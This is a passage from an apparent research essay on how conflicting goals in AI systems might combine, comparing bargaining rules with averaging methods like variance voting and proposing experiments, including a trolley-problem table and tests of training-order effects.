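The support for both persona results is mathematical. Lee and colleagues describe the results as a theoretical baseline and say that the members in them need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model. To test the claim about Waluigi, researchers would have to find a way to measure the two weights separately, then train the model to behave more helpfully and see whether the opposing weight rose.

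### Forced choices and a single utility function

Another approach is to ask a language model what it prefers and check whether the answers fit one utility function. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models many choices between pairs of outcomes, fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness, and found that more capable models made more coherent choices.

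If larger models have more coherent preferences, that would fit the idea that conflicting goals consolidate as systems become more capable, but it wouldn't show how the coherence arose. Training could have averaged the goals, subagents could have bargained over them, or there may never have been separate goals to reconcile.

Forced choices can also make preferences look more complete than they are, because the standard models for analysing them treat conflict as noise. Flanigan and Si make this point in their work on people. If a model fits someone's answers closely, the answers are orderly, but the person may still have felt conflicted.

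The same thing could happen with the data-centre scheduler. If it picked the fast and thrifty plans equally often, a model with one utility function would fit its choices perfectly by giving both plans the same utility. As in the small improvement argument, an experimenter could look for a gap by replacing the fast plan with the trimmed fast plan and checking whether the scheduler chose it more often than the original.

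A test like this needs many repetitions because the expected change may be small. With 400 independent choices, chance alone can move the result by five percentage points in either direction. The experimenter would also need to vary the wording and order of the options, since a model might favour whichever option comes first.

Another option is to let the model report indecision. Flanigan and Si cite a 2024 study of language model training by Liu and colleagues, which found that ignoring ties makes it harder to learn preferences accurately. But a language model that reports feeling torn may only be repeating how people talk about hard choices, so researchers would still want to check its report against its behaviour when the options change slightly.

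### Telling bargaining from averaging

The clearest sign of bargaining would be a choice that depends on the disagreement point, which a fixed weighted sum ignores.

Suppose, for example, that five people are at risk in the three-option trolley problem, both theories have equal credence, and the subagents can agree on a lottery. The table compares Nash's bargaining rule with variance voting, using the scales from the single-decision version.

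| What happens without an agreement | Utilitarian's score | Deontologist's score | Choice under Nash's bargaining rule | Choice under variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trolley carries on | −5 | 0 | Do nothing | Divert |
| A fair lottery picks one theory to decide | −3 | −2 | Divert | Divert |
| A breakdown that is bad for both | −10 | −10 | Divert | Divert |
| A breakdown that is bad mainly for the utilitarian | −10 | −2 | Do nothing five times in six, otherwise divert | Divert |

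The last two rows make the best test because they differ only in how bad a breakdown would be for the deontologist, and the breakdown never happens in either case. Yet under Nash's rule the agent goes from always diverting the trolley to usually doing nothing. The first row is weaker evidence because doing nothing is the default there, so the agent might just tend to stick with defaults.

Even in the last two rows, an agent that averages could change its behaviour if it had experienced breakdowns during training. Variance voting calculates its scales from the situations the agent meets, and a very bad outcome stretches them, as the doomsday option did. The experimenter would therefore have to keep the trained system fixed and change only what it is told would follow a deadlock. A language model might still change its behaviour because that information hints at what the experimenter wants.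 To separate this explanation from bargaining, the experimenter could vary the fallback in both directions and check whether the size of each shift in behaviour matched a bargaining rule's prediction.

Other signs of bargaining are less reliable. Adding an option the agent never chooses can change the result under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but also under variance voting, which is a form of averaging. Strictly preferring a lottery to each of its possible outcomes rules out a fixed weighted sum, and Nash's rule sometimes requires this preference. But an agent could also have it because it learned from human writing that tossing a coin is fair.

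Raising the stakes for one subagent helps distinguish a new bargain from fixed weights. In the example of the hour of computing time, A's share on B's busy days stayed the same under a new bargain but shrank under the old weights. A system that had consolidated through a single early bargain would keep the weights from that bargain and later look like an ordinary weighted sum, so a test for bargaining has to take place before or during consolidation.

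None of the experiments or models described so far includes such a test. Nash voting and variance voting have no fallback to change. Navon and colleagues' method has one, but it is always the current network. Lee and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, and Mazeika and colleagues measured the preferences of already trained models.

Testing for history dependence would require a different experiment. Researchers could train several copies of a network on the same examples for two conflicting goals, changing only which goal came first, and then give every copy the same mixed training. If copies trained in different orders then differed more in how they weighed the goals than copies trained in the same order with different random numbers, the order of training would have affected their final preferences. Bargaining could be the reason, but it could also be that later training had not yet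 erased what the network learned first, so the experimenters would have to continue the mixed training long enough to see whether the difference faded. They could then change the fallback in the copies that still differed.
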